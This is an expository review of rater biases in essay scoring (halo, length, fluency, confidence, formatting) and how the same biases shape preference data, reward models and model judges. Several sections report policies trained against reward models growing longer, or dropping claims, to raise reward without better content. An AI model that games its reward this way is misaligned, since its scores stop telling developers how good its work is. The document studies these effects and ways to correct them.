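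Those three raters hardly affected the results. Allowing for halo changed examinees' ranks by less than one place on average, out of 206, and the new model fitted the scores no better than the ordinary one. But the raters had scored only about 30 essays each and most of the criteria were similar in difficulty, both of which make halo raters hard to identify. The model could also fail to detect a rater who marked the harder criteria lower but added a point to every criterion whenever an essay made a good impression.

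Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and consequences of halo error*, reviewed the usual account of halo and concluded that every major part of it was wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo is common, that it inflates correlations and that it does harm. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures of rating quality in applied research. A year earlier, Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, had pointed out that researchers did not agree on a definition of halo.

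A low correlation between criteria does not prove that the scoring is good. A rater who picked every score at random would show no halo, and training raters to spread their scores out could make them less accurate. This is a strong objection to ranking raters by how much their scores on different criteria correlate. It is a much weaker objection to the evidence from the altered essays, because the researchers saw the scores for the arguments change when they knew the arguments were the same.

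### Separate attributes in preference data

Raters give each response several scores in some datasets for training reward models. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, they rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers can train a reward model to predict each attribute and then decide how much weight to give each one.

A high correlation between helpfulness and correctness would be expected in such data even without illusory halo, because a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Correctness and coherence are a better pair to examine, since a false answer can be coherent. But stronger language models tend to be both more accurate and more coherent, so responses from a mix of strong and weak models would show true halo on this pair too.

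Averaging several raters' scores can help show where a correlation between criteria comes from. In the earlier example, the real qualities correlated at 0.2 and the scores at 0.6. Averaging three raters' scores lowers the correlation to 0.4 if their impressions of each response are independent, because the variance of g falls to a third, but leaves it at 0.6 if they all have the same impression. In real data, averaging also reduces random error, which raises the correlation, so a developer would have to estimate that error separately.

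The difference matters because a reward model's only input is the text. The model can learn an impression that many raters share if something in the text predicts it, whereas one rater's passing mood only adds noise to the labels. If that impression comes from polish, for example, the model will learn to predict higher scores for both correctness and coherence when the text is polished. A confident tone could have the same effect if it leads raters to notice fewer errors.

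Trüb and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on the trainees' scores for grammatical correctness would learn to rely mainly on spelling and vocabulary. It could predict the trainees' scores on new stories quite accurately, but the component its developer labelled "grammar" would mostly measure something other than grammar.

Averaging the attribute scores can make the problem worse. In the same example, the real quality and the shared impression each account for half the variance in a single attribute score. If a developer averages three such scores to get an overall reward, the real qualities partly cancel, because a response that is strong on one may be weak on another, and the variance of their average falls from 1 to 0.47. The impression is the same in all three scores, so its variance remains 1, and it accounts for 68 percent of the variance in the reward. Subtracting one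 attribute score from another would remove the impression, but the result would measure only the difference between two qualities.

Switching to comparisons doesn't help either, because g, unlike severity, can differ between the two responses. A developer who suspects halo could borrow designs from essay research. They could have different raters score different attributes, or insert a factual error into a response without changing its style and see whether the coherence score falls.

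### Halo in model judges

Model judges can score several criteria in a single answer, so they might also show halo. Sunkavalli tested for it in the August 2026 audit of 12 judges by correlating their residuals across the five criteria for the Brazilian essays. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli also calculated this statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English essays and found 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.15 when pooled. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure by just enough to pass the threshold Sunkavalli had set for excess halo.

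However, the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set.

| English essays | Model judges, median | Model judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
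| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The apparent excess disappeared. No judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set, and most showed less than both.

The human raters' residual correlations also rose, from between 0.00 and 0.26 when they were analyzed alone to between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis, although their scores were the same. This is probably because residuals measure departures from a consensus. When the model contained only the human raters, it would have treated any impression they shared as part of the essay's quality. Once 11 judges were added, the judges largely determined the consensus, and the human raters' shared impressions showed up as departures from it.

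By the same logic, the joint analysis may understate the judges' halo, since it would count any impression most of them share as quality. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than people, and notes that the second comparison was commissioned only after the first gave a positive result.

Separating the criteria reduced the judges' halo. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score 125 Brazilian essays again, using a separate call for each of the five criteria so that a judge could not see the scores it had already given. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is close to what Lai and colleagues did with people, but it is much easier to arrange because one model can replace five separate raters by making five calls instead of one.

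The remaining halo may have the same cause as the bias that separate human raters share, since a judge asked only about grammar still reads the whole essay. The test also did not show that the separate scores were more accurate. A developer who uses separate calls would still need to check each criterion's scores on essays or responses in which only that quality has changed.

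## Length bias in essay scores and reward models

Raters who prefer the longer of two essays may be following the rubric if that essay makes more points. If it only uses more words to make the same points, they are probably rewarding length itself, and a reward model trained on their judgments can learn to score longer essays higher for the same reason.

### When a preference for length is a bias

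A rater, reward model or model judge has a length bias if changing a text's length but not its content changes its score in a way the rubric doesn't justify. Giving a padded essay extra credit is a length bias, and so is rejecting a correct answer because it is long.

An experiment on length bias needs two versions of a text that differ in length but answer the same question with the same claims, examples and mistakes. Their tone and formatting should also match, because if the longer version had more headings or sounded more confident, the experiment would test several features at once. Spelling errors need care too, because at the same rate per 100 words, the longer version contains more of them.

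It is hard to say how the scores of a response and its padded version should compare. Padding wastes the reader's time, so a rubric that rewards concision would justify a slightly lower score for the padded version. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using questions with a definite answer, because a correct response should score higher than an incorrect one regardless of padding.

Most essay studies only correlate length with scores, which can't isolate the bias. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out severity, a rater's impression of a text is θ + w · f, where f is now its length. Let θ and f each have a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

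correlation of score and length = (r + w) / √(1 + w² + 2rw)

The correlation between length and score is 0.62 if r is 0.62 and w is 0, meaning that better essays tend to be longer and the rater gives no credit for length. The correlation is also 0.62 if r is only 0.2 and w is 0.57. Only w is a length bias, because r describes the essays and would be the same whoever scored them.

### Length and scores on timed essays

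The SAT, an American college admissions test, added a 25-minute essay in March 2005. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, soon complained in the *Los Angeles Times* article *New SAT* that a person could guess a sample essay's score from across a room by looking at its length. He also told a reporter that scoring the essays by length alone would give the right score more than 90 percent of the time.

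The College Board, which runs the SAT, checked the claim on 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, 2007) found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score overall, and between 0.57 and 0.68 on each of the six essay questions. Length therefore explained 39 percent of the variance in scores. On the SAT's scale of 2 to 12, essays that were 100 words longer scored about 1.3 points higher on average. Predicting each score from word count gave a typical error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for predicting the average score every time.

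That is a strong relationship for such a crude measure, but much weaker than Perelman claimed. He looked at a few published samples, including the set used to train raters. Essays chosen to illustrate the score levels are probably clearer cases than ordinary ones. One essay in the College Board's data scored 11 with only 220 words, though the average was 290.

Raters in the study may also have responded to how long an essay looked. Some students believed that reaching the second page would help. Those who reached it averaged 7.4 points, compared with 5.3 for those who didn't. After Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for word count, a gap of 0.7 points remained. Essays with the same word count should reach the second page mainly because of large handwriting or wide spacing. But when staff counted the words in some essays twice, the two counts were within two words of each other only 77 percent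 of the time, and such errors would leave some of the effect of actual length in the gap.

Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* later compared tests that gave students different amounts of time. The last column below converts the share of variance into a correlation.

| Time allowed | Score variance explained by length | Correlation |
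|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40 to 60% | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 1 hour | About 20% | 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed coursework | 1.7% | 0.13 |

The College Board's 39 percent is at the bottom of Perelman's range for 25-minute essays, but it is not an independent check because his compilation includes that study. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a broader review for ETS, *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005). It reports that most of the studies Powers reviewed found correlations between essay length and score of 0.50 to 0.70, or 25 to 49 percent of the variance. Perelman's 60 percent is therefore unusually high, though Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite a study in which word count and its square explained 53 percent.

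The decline with time is hard to interpret because the tests also differed in their students, questions and word limits. The coursework essays, written for a first-year psychology class, had a limit of 1,250 words. A limit makes lengths more alike, which lowers the correlation between length and score even if raters give the same credit for each word. If the spread of lengths on the SAT had been a quarter as wide, with everything else unchanged, length would have explained less than 4 percent of the variance in scores instead of 39 percent. The 1.7 percent may therefore result as much from the word limit as from the extra time.

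### Do raters reward bulk?

Perelman argues that a short test on an unfamiliar topic rewards students for producing words regardless of content. The College Board argues in its defence that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, which is part of the scoring criteria. On this view, able writers produce longer essays in timed tests because they think of more to say and write it down faster.

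The decline with time fits the second view somewhat better. How much a student writes in 25 minutes depends heavily on fluency, but almost anyone can write as much as they want in three days, so length is then weaker evidence about the writer. A preference for long essays should affect scores however much time students had. Perelman's main complaint still applies under either view, since a test that mostly measures how fast people can write about an unfamiliar topic may be a poor measure of writing ability.

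A primary-school study that Fleckenstein and colleagues review is also evidence against the idea that raters reward length in general. Text length correlated at 0.62 with content ratings but at only 0.09 with spelling and grammar ratings. If long texts had simply impressed the raters, spelling and grammar scores should have risen with length too, as they tend to when there is a halo effect.

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length itself from the effect of quality. They first analysed 2,389 essays that secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland wrote in 30 minutes for an English test. Trained ETS raters scored the essays. Length still predicted scores after the analysis controlled for the students' English, which suggests that better English alone didn't explain why longer essays scored higher. However, the measures of English were school grades, reading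 and listening tests, and the students' own confidence in their writing. None measured how well a student could build an argument, so the remaining effect of length could still reflect the quality of the essays.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers scored essays chosen so that long and short ones had the same expert scores. The trainees scored the long essays lower than the short ones. They may have failed to appreciate what the long essays contained. Or the experts may have had a length bias, in which case a long essay they gave a 3 would be worse than a short essay they gave a 3, and unbiased trainees would have scored it lower. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the essays had different content and the experts' scores were the only measure of quality.

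Rater experience does not seem to reduce the correlation between essay length and score. Two studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite found it slightly stronger among experienced raters than among novices. One suggested remedy is to train raters on sample essays that vary in length at every score level, including short essays with top scores and long ones with low scores.

Kobrin and colleagues proposed an experiment that would settle much of this, in which raters score essays that have the same topic and examples and differ only in length. Researchers could realistically lengthen the essays with "shell language", ready-made phrasing that fits almost any topic. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013) studied shell language as a possible way for students to add length without substance. Until someone runs such an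 experiment on trained raters at scale, it is fair to read much of the correlation as reflecting real differences between essays, and to treat the size of any bias as unknown.

Length also affects how accurately people score. *Features of difficult-to-score essays* (2016) examined which essays raters found hardest to score correctly. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* reports that essay length and vocabulary variety together explained 25 percent of the variance in how easy essays were to score, with shorter essays and those with more varied vocabulary being easier. If the same is true of chatbot responses, labels on pairs of long responses will be noisier, and a reward model trained on equal numbers of labels for short and long responses will be less reliable on the long ones.

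Automated essay scorers learned the association between length and score too. Chodorow and Burstein (2004) reported in *Beyond Essay Length* that an early version of ETS's e-rater explained little of the variation in scores beyond what essay length already explained.

### Length in preference data and reward models

In 2023, reward models could turn a slight preference for longer responses into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then used those models to train small language models. The first dataset, WebGPT, contains long answers to general questions, labelled by human raters. The Stack labels came from votes on technical answers posted online, and software generated the RLCD labels. Lengths are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process.

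| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average response before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average response after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer response only slightly more than half the time, yet length and reward correlated at 0.72 across responses to the same prompt. A weak signal can dominate a model's rewards if the model has learned no stronger one. For example, if a model gives length a weight of 0.2 and everything else a combined weight of 0.1, its rewards will correlate with length at 0.89. Singhal and colleagues found evidence of this in the training records. The reward models gave nearly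 equal rewards to the two responses in most pairs, and when they gave a much higher reward to the response raters had rejected, that response was usually the longer one.

To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. An improvement in something other than length should raise rewards among responses of similar length. On WebGPT, rewards within each bin barely changed. Few of the trained model's responses were as short as the original ones, so there was little to compare. But when a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, length still accounted for about 85 percent of the gain. The Stack responses were already near the maximum length, which limited how much they could gain from getting longer.

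Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave a response the highest reward when it reached a target length. Model judges preferred the resulting policy to the original one in 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. Policies trained with real reward models won 58, 58 and 63 percent. Any preference the judges had for long responses can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model produced even longer text but won only 48 percent of the time.

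These results show that the reward models had learned little beyond answer length. They don't establish a length bias as defined above, because the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

The skew is also small in an older Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs, analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026). Preferred responses were 2.87 words longer on average, and most pairs differed little in length. Adding length as a separate input raised a reward model's accuracy from 72 to 75 percent, a smaller gain than from adding measures of toxicity or relevance to the prompt. This is evidence that length had only a modest influence on those raters' choices, but a small skew in the labels does not guarantee a small change in the policy.

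*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that when models were trained against a reward for summarising posts, their summaries doubled in length, even though the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Averaging the rewards from five separately trained reward models did not prevent this, because all five had learned to reward longer summaries. On another task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

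A slight skew can grow because of the training objective. Suppose a response one standard deviation longer than another wins 55 percent of the time, which corresponds to an extra reward of 0.2. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty β multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is now the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If lengths start out normally distributed, this moves the average length by 0.2/β standard deviations. With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the average would move by 5 standard deviations. Actual training may stop well short of that, but a slight preference for the longer of two ordinary responses doesn't show that raters want responses that long.

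### Judges compared with people

Model judges seem to favour longer responses more than people do, at least when the difference in length is large. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and 12 model judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9 percent of comparisons and people did so in 60.2 percent. When rating overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response about equally often if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often if it was at least twice as long as the other.

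Comparing judges with people on the same pairs helps separate length bias from credit for useful content. Both can credit a longer response for containing more useful material, so subtracting one rate from the other largely cancels that credit. The gap therefore suggests that judges give length more weight than people do, though it can't show which weighting is right. A judge might credit material near the end of a long answer that a tired person skimmed.

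The gap was 6.5 points on naturalness but only 1.4 on relevance. In Hindi the judges chose longer responses slightly less often than people did, but that reversal disappeared when Mikhailov and colleagues left out three judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. The judges included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the gap may well be different for their successors.

### Why corrections overshoot

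Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses from two anonymous models, has published style-controlled rankings since 2024. These rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for features of the responses. With length as the only feature, it is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + w · x)

where s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the models that wrote the two responses, and x is the difference in length divided by the total length. Fitting the formula to many votes gives a strength for every model and a single w. Ranking the models by strength then predicts which would win if responses were equally long.

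Suppose model A's responses are twice as long as model B's, so x is 1/3, and A wins 60 percent of the votes. For that win rate, the terms in the brackets must add up to 0.41. If w is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of that and the difference in strength for 0.11, so A would win only about 53 percent of the votes at equal length. Estimating w requires lengths to vary from one response to the next. If A's responses were always exactly twice as long as B's, we could not separate A's strength from the effect of its length using votes between these two models, just as we can't separate severity from quality in scores when raters share no texts.

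This regression doesn't hold content fixed. If a model's longer responses win because they are more complete, w includes the value of that completeness, and the ranking removes that credit from models that write thorough answers. A style-controlled ranking shows how much a model's position depends on length, but not how much of that dependence is bias.

The same problem affects any correction that tries to remove the association between length and score. With θ and f scaled as before, a regression of scores on length has a slope of r + w. Subtracting (r + w) · f from the score leaves

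θ + w · f − (r + w) · f = θ − r · f

The corrected score penalises length by r, the amount by which better responses tend to be longer. If the original bias towards long responses, w, is 0.2 and r is 0.3, the correction replaces that bias with one of 0.3 against them. The right correction would subtract only w · f, but w can't be estimated from scores and lengths alone.

Balancing the training data has a similar flaw. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until preferred responses were, for example, 20 tokens longer as often as 20 tokens shorter. If longer responses are better on average, this removes some of the pairs where raters were right to prefer the longer one. On WebGPT, balancing cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, worse than always choosing the longer response. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 7 points and the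 correlation hardly changed.

The results on Stack were better. Accuracy fell from 70 to 62 percent, but the policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote shorter responses than the original model. Judges preferred its responses to those of the standard trained policy 57 percent of the time. Technical answers may have other features that a reward model can learn once length stops being useful.

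More recent reward models have a problem that fits this account. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems in an experiment much like the one at the start of this section. For each problem, they had a language model write an incorrect answer averaging 184 words and a correct one averaging 171, then expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one, and whether lengthening the correct answer changed that rate. An unbiased reward model should do equally well with both versions.

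All five models failed the test. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually chose the correct answer when it was the longer one. Because only correct answers were padded, its length bias made it look more accurate. Several newer models, whose makers had selected training data to avoid rewarding verbosity, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues observed that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and make later results worse.

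When the model expanded the solutions, it may also have changed their tone or introduced mistakes. But the questions and final answers stayed the same, so this is much better evidence than a correlation between reward and length.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also propose a correction they call probe nulling. A reward model represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, h, and its final step, called the reward head, turns h into the reward. Probe nulling changes h before it reaches the reward head.

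1. Run the reward model on many correct answers in both short and long versions, and record h for each.
2. Average h over the long versions, average it over the short versions, and subtract the second average from the first. Rescale the result so that its length as a vector is 1. This is the probe, p, the direction in which h tends to move when an answer gets longer.
3. For any new response, calculate p · h, which measures how far h extends in that direction.
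4. Replace h with h − (p · h)p, which has no component in the direction of p, and let the reward head score it as usual.

Suppose h has two numbers, p is (0.6, 0.8), and the reward head adds the first number in h to half the second. A short answer with h = (2, 1) has a reward of 2.5. Padding it moves h three units along p, to (3.8, 3.4), and raises the reward to 5.5. For the short answer, p · h is 2, so step 4 subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the padded answer, p · h is 5, so step 4 subtracts (3, 4) and also leaves (0.8, −0.6), which gives both versions a reward of 0.5.

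The method fits the definition of length bias better than a length penalty does, because the probe comes from pairs with the same question and the same correct answer. It estimates the effect of w without including r. It can also correct a bias in either direction, since it doesn't assume that the reward model scores long text higher. On the mathematics problems, it significantly reduced the gap between short and long correct answers.

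On RewardBench 2, a varied set of test prompts, the correction reduced the older model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for one newer model built on Llama. That newer model gave higher rewards to longer responses overall but still penalised extra length in correct answers to the mathematics problems. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have added a length penalty and made the bias worse.

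The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The researchers called this loss acceptable because it was statistically within a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems the probe had not used, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

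Fein and colleagues also had the reward models choose among 64 responses to general requests. They built new probes from general requests instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because a probe's quality depends on the data used to build it. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length for responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Even 0.10 is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, although they used different prompts and responses.

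Probe nulling can still overcorrect. A long solution may explain each step as well as repeat it, and the method removes everything that lies in the same direction. That does little harm when only correctness matters, but when someone asks for a detailed explanation, part of what the correction removes may be what they wanted. The mathematics test has no prompts of that kind, so a developer would need to add some. Each would come with two equally long responses, one that covers more of what the user asked for and one that is padded. The developer could then check that the corrected reward model still prefers the first.

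## Fluent, confident and well-presented text

Fluency is harder to study than length because researchers use "fluency" for three different qualities. One is correct, smooth language, with few spelling mistakes or clumsy sentences. Psychologists often mean how easy a text feels to read, which also depends on things like the typeface. People may also call writing fluent because the writer sounds confident.

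Whether a rater should reward these qualities depends on the construct.

| Quality | Writing ability | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, smooth language | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts if mistakes would hinder the reader |
| Ease of reading | Clear sentences count, neat handwriting doesn't | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Confident tone | Counts if the task is to persuade | Doesn't count | Counts if the evidence justifies it |

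Confident tone is a difficult case because it can carry information. If a drug is 70 percent likely to be safe for a patient, "probably safe" is a better answer than "certainly safe", even if the drug turns out to be safe. A rater who ignored tone would score the two answers equally. Raters are biased when they give credit for confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

Even when essays are judged for writing ability, people disagree about how much polish should count. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers from six occupations to sort 300 student essays into nine grades without a rubric. About a third of the essays received all nine grades, and the typical correlation between two readers was only 0.31. The readers fell into five groups that differed in the weight they gave to ideas, organisation, mechanics, wording and personal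 style. Developers who ask for an overall preference without saying what should count may get a similar mixture of standards, so how much polish raises their reward model's scores will depend partly on which raters they hired.

### Same content, different presentation

Raters score an essay lower when it is harder to read or contains more mistakes. In a 2011 meta-analysis of experiments, *It Is More Than Just the Message*, Graham, Harris and Hebert found that poor handwriting and spelling errors both lowered scores for writing quality. The handwriting effect is more clearly a bias, since few rubrics mention handwriting, whereas a rater judging overall quality may be entitled to deduct something for spelling. That does not justify the lower scores the trainee teachers gave for support for arguments after researchers had added only spelling and punctuation errors.

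Content can still matter more than presentation. In *How Characteristics of Student Essays Influence Teachers' Evaluations* (1979), Sarah Freedman rewrote student essays to make their content, organisation, sentence structure or mechanics stronger or weaker. Content had the largest effect on scores, followed by organisation, while mechanics and sentence structure mattered mainly in well-organised essays. But Freedman chose how much to change each quality, so the order of these effects might differ for two chatbot responses with nearly the same content.

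Impressive language can also backfire. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in graduate-school application essays with their longest synonyms, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. The substitutions probably made some sentences wrong as well as pompous, so they changed more than the presentation. Another experiment changed only the typeface, and readers thought the author less intelligent when it was hard to read. But when the print was faint because the printer was obviously low on toner, they rated the author more highly than when the print was clear, apparently because they overcorrected for the difficulty. People can evidently discount poor presentation if they know its cause, though not very precisely.

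The best-known demonstration that style can replace substance is *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on game theory in medical education, and coached him to deliver a charming talk full of contradictions and invented terms. Three audiences of educators and mental health professionals, 55 people in all, mostly rated it favourably.

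Critics pointed out that the study had no comparison lecture with real content and no test of what the audience had learned. In 2014 Peer and Babad showed the original recording to students and asked them directly whether they had learned from it. Like the original audience, the students rated the lecture favourably, but they didn't think they had learned much. Their favourable ratings may have been honest answers to questions about delivery. Developers risk misreading ratings in the same way if they ask raters which response they prefer and treat the answer as a judgment of accuracy.

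### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in language model responses that sounded confident. The researchers had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. For some responses, they gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language; other responses had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers looked for errors in the 1,500 responses, and separate groups rated quality and assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

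| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error they marked was real, the crowdworkers found only about 57 percent of the errors in cautious responses and 9 percent of those in assertive ones. The researchers found 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These counts are too small to give precise error rates, and chance could produce the difference. But they don't support the crowdworkers' impression that assertive responses were more accurate.

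A larger problem is that the models wrote new responses for each instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and their errors may have been easier to spot. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. That correlation could reflect bias, or models may sound more confident when they have a better answer.

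In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Some explanations were sound, and others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"), but kept the content the same. People reported an error in 50.4 percent of hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones.

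These percentages appear to include the sound explanations, because people found fault with about 58 percent of the flawed ones on average. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, but probably not all of it, since people found fault with only 15.5 percent of sound explanations. The confident tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. So a confident tone could make a rater miss an error without making the rater feel more impressed by the answer.

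Hedging can help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but it also lowers their opinion of the answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people read messages from someone placing puzzle pieces and rated how likely each placement was to be correct. Only 36 percent of the placements were correct.

| Version | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Gap in ratings between right and wrong placements |
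|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| More detailed message | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged message | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Visible puzzle board | 53.7 | 83.3 | 26.6 |
| "Self-hedged" message | 61.5 | 56.6 | 8.8 |

With generic messages, people rated wrong placements as highly as right ones. Hedged messages helped them about as much as seeing the board did. In an exploratory part of the study, self-hedged messages sounded just as unsure but helped much less, so a doubtful tone was not enough. A reward model that simply gave more credit for hedging would not distinguish between these two kinds of message.

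More confident answers are not always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how strongly they believed various claims before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also changed beliefs but led fewer people to switch sides. Explicit confidence labels may matter even less than wording. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), displaying high or low confidence had a statistically significant effect on perceived accuracy, but the effect accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

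Together, these experiments make it likely that confident wording hides some errors from ordinary readers. They give little evidence of how much such wording affects preference labels, because none of them had people choose between two responses that differed only in tone.

### What experienced readers notice

By 2021, language models could write smoothly enough that inexperienced readers couldn't tell their text from a person's. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers stories, news articles and recipes. They identified the source correctly 57.9 percent of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, but only 49.9 percent when those texts came from its successor, GPT-3. About two thirds of the guesses in the GPT-3 group were "human".

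The readers' reasons are more relevant here than their accuracy, since a reader can mistake a machine's text for a person's without overrating it. The researchers labeled the reasons in a sample of 150 explanations, and 47 percent of the labels concerned form, such as spelling or tone, while 25 percent concerned content. Readers cited the same features as evidence that a person wrote the text and that a machine did. Three kinds of short training raised accuracy to 55 percent at most.

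Long experience with language models works much better for detecting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, recruited five people who often used language models to write or edit. Without further training, their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some of the machine-written ones had been through an extra step to disguise their origin. Four people with less experience labelled 57 percent of the machine-written articles as AI-generated, but also 52 percent of the human ones.

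The experts succeeded while relying heavily on style, including overused words such as "crucial" and formulaic sentences and endings, along with subtler signs such as a lack of originality. Inexperienced readers also looked at style but misread it, for example by treating any unusual word as a sign of AI. The experts' skill can go out of date. One expert recognised at least 87 percent of the articles by earlier models but only 17 percent of those by o1-Pro, a newer one, after relying too much on signs of informality.

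Raters with relevant knowledge can also catch substantive errors. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people evaluating healthcare chatbots found accuracy harder to judge than clarity or conciseness, but they still penalised subtle factual errors and missing information that two model judges tended to overlook. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), however, evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency and apparent completeness in answers where dense information hid errors. Polish therefore does not always mislead human raters, and replacing them with model judges may not solve the problem.

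### Formatting in votes and model judgments

Formatting can make a response easier to use, so some preference for it is reasonable. A numbered list usually presents a recipe better than one long paragraph does, but bold text in every sentence is harder to justify.

People tend to vote for formatted answers, although the formatting features are difficult to separate. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. Its voters, who are unpaid and need no account, had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from the site and finds that, of five formatting features, bold text has the strongest association with winning.

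The estimated advantage for bold text was 27 percent when the analysis included no other formatting, and 19 percent when it also included lists, headers, emoji and code blocks. The advantage for lists fell from 16.8 to 6.6 percent. Responses with bold text often have lists and headers too, so an estimate for one feature alone includes some of the effect of the others. Adjusting for style significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models. Even the adjusted figures may partly reflect content, as with Chatbot Arena's adjustment for length.

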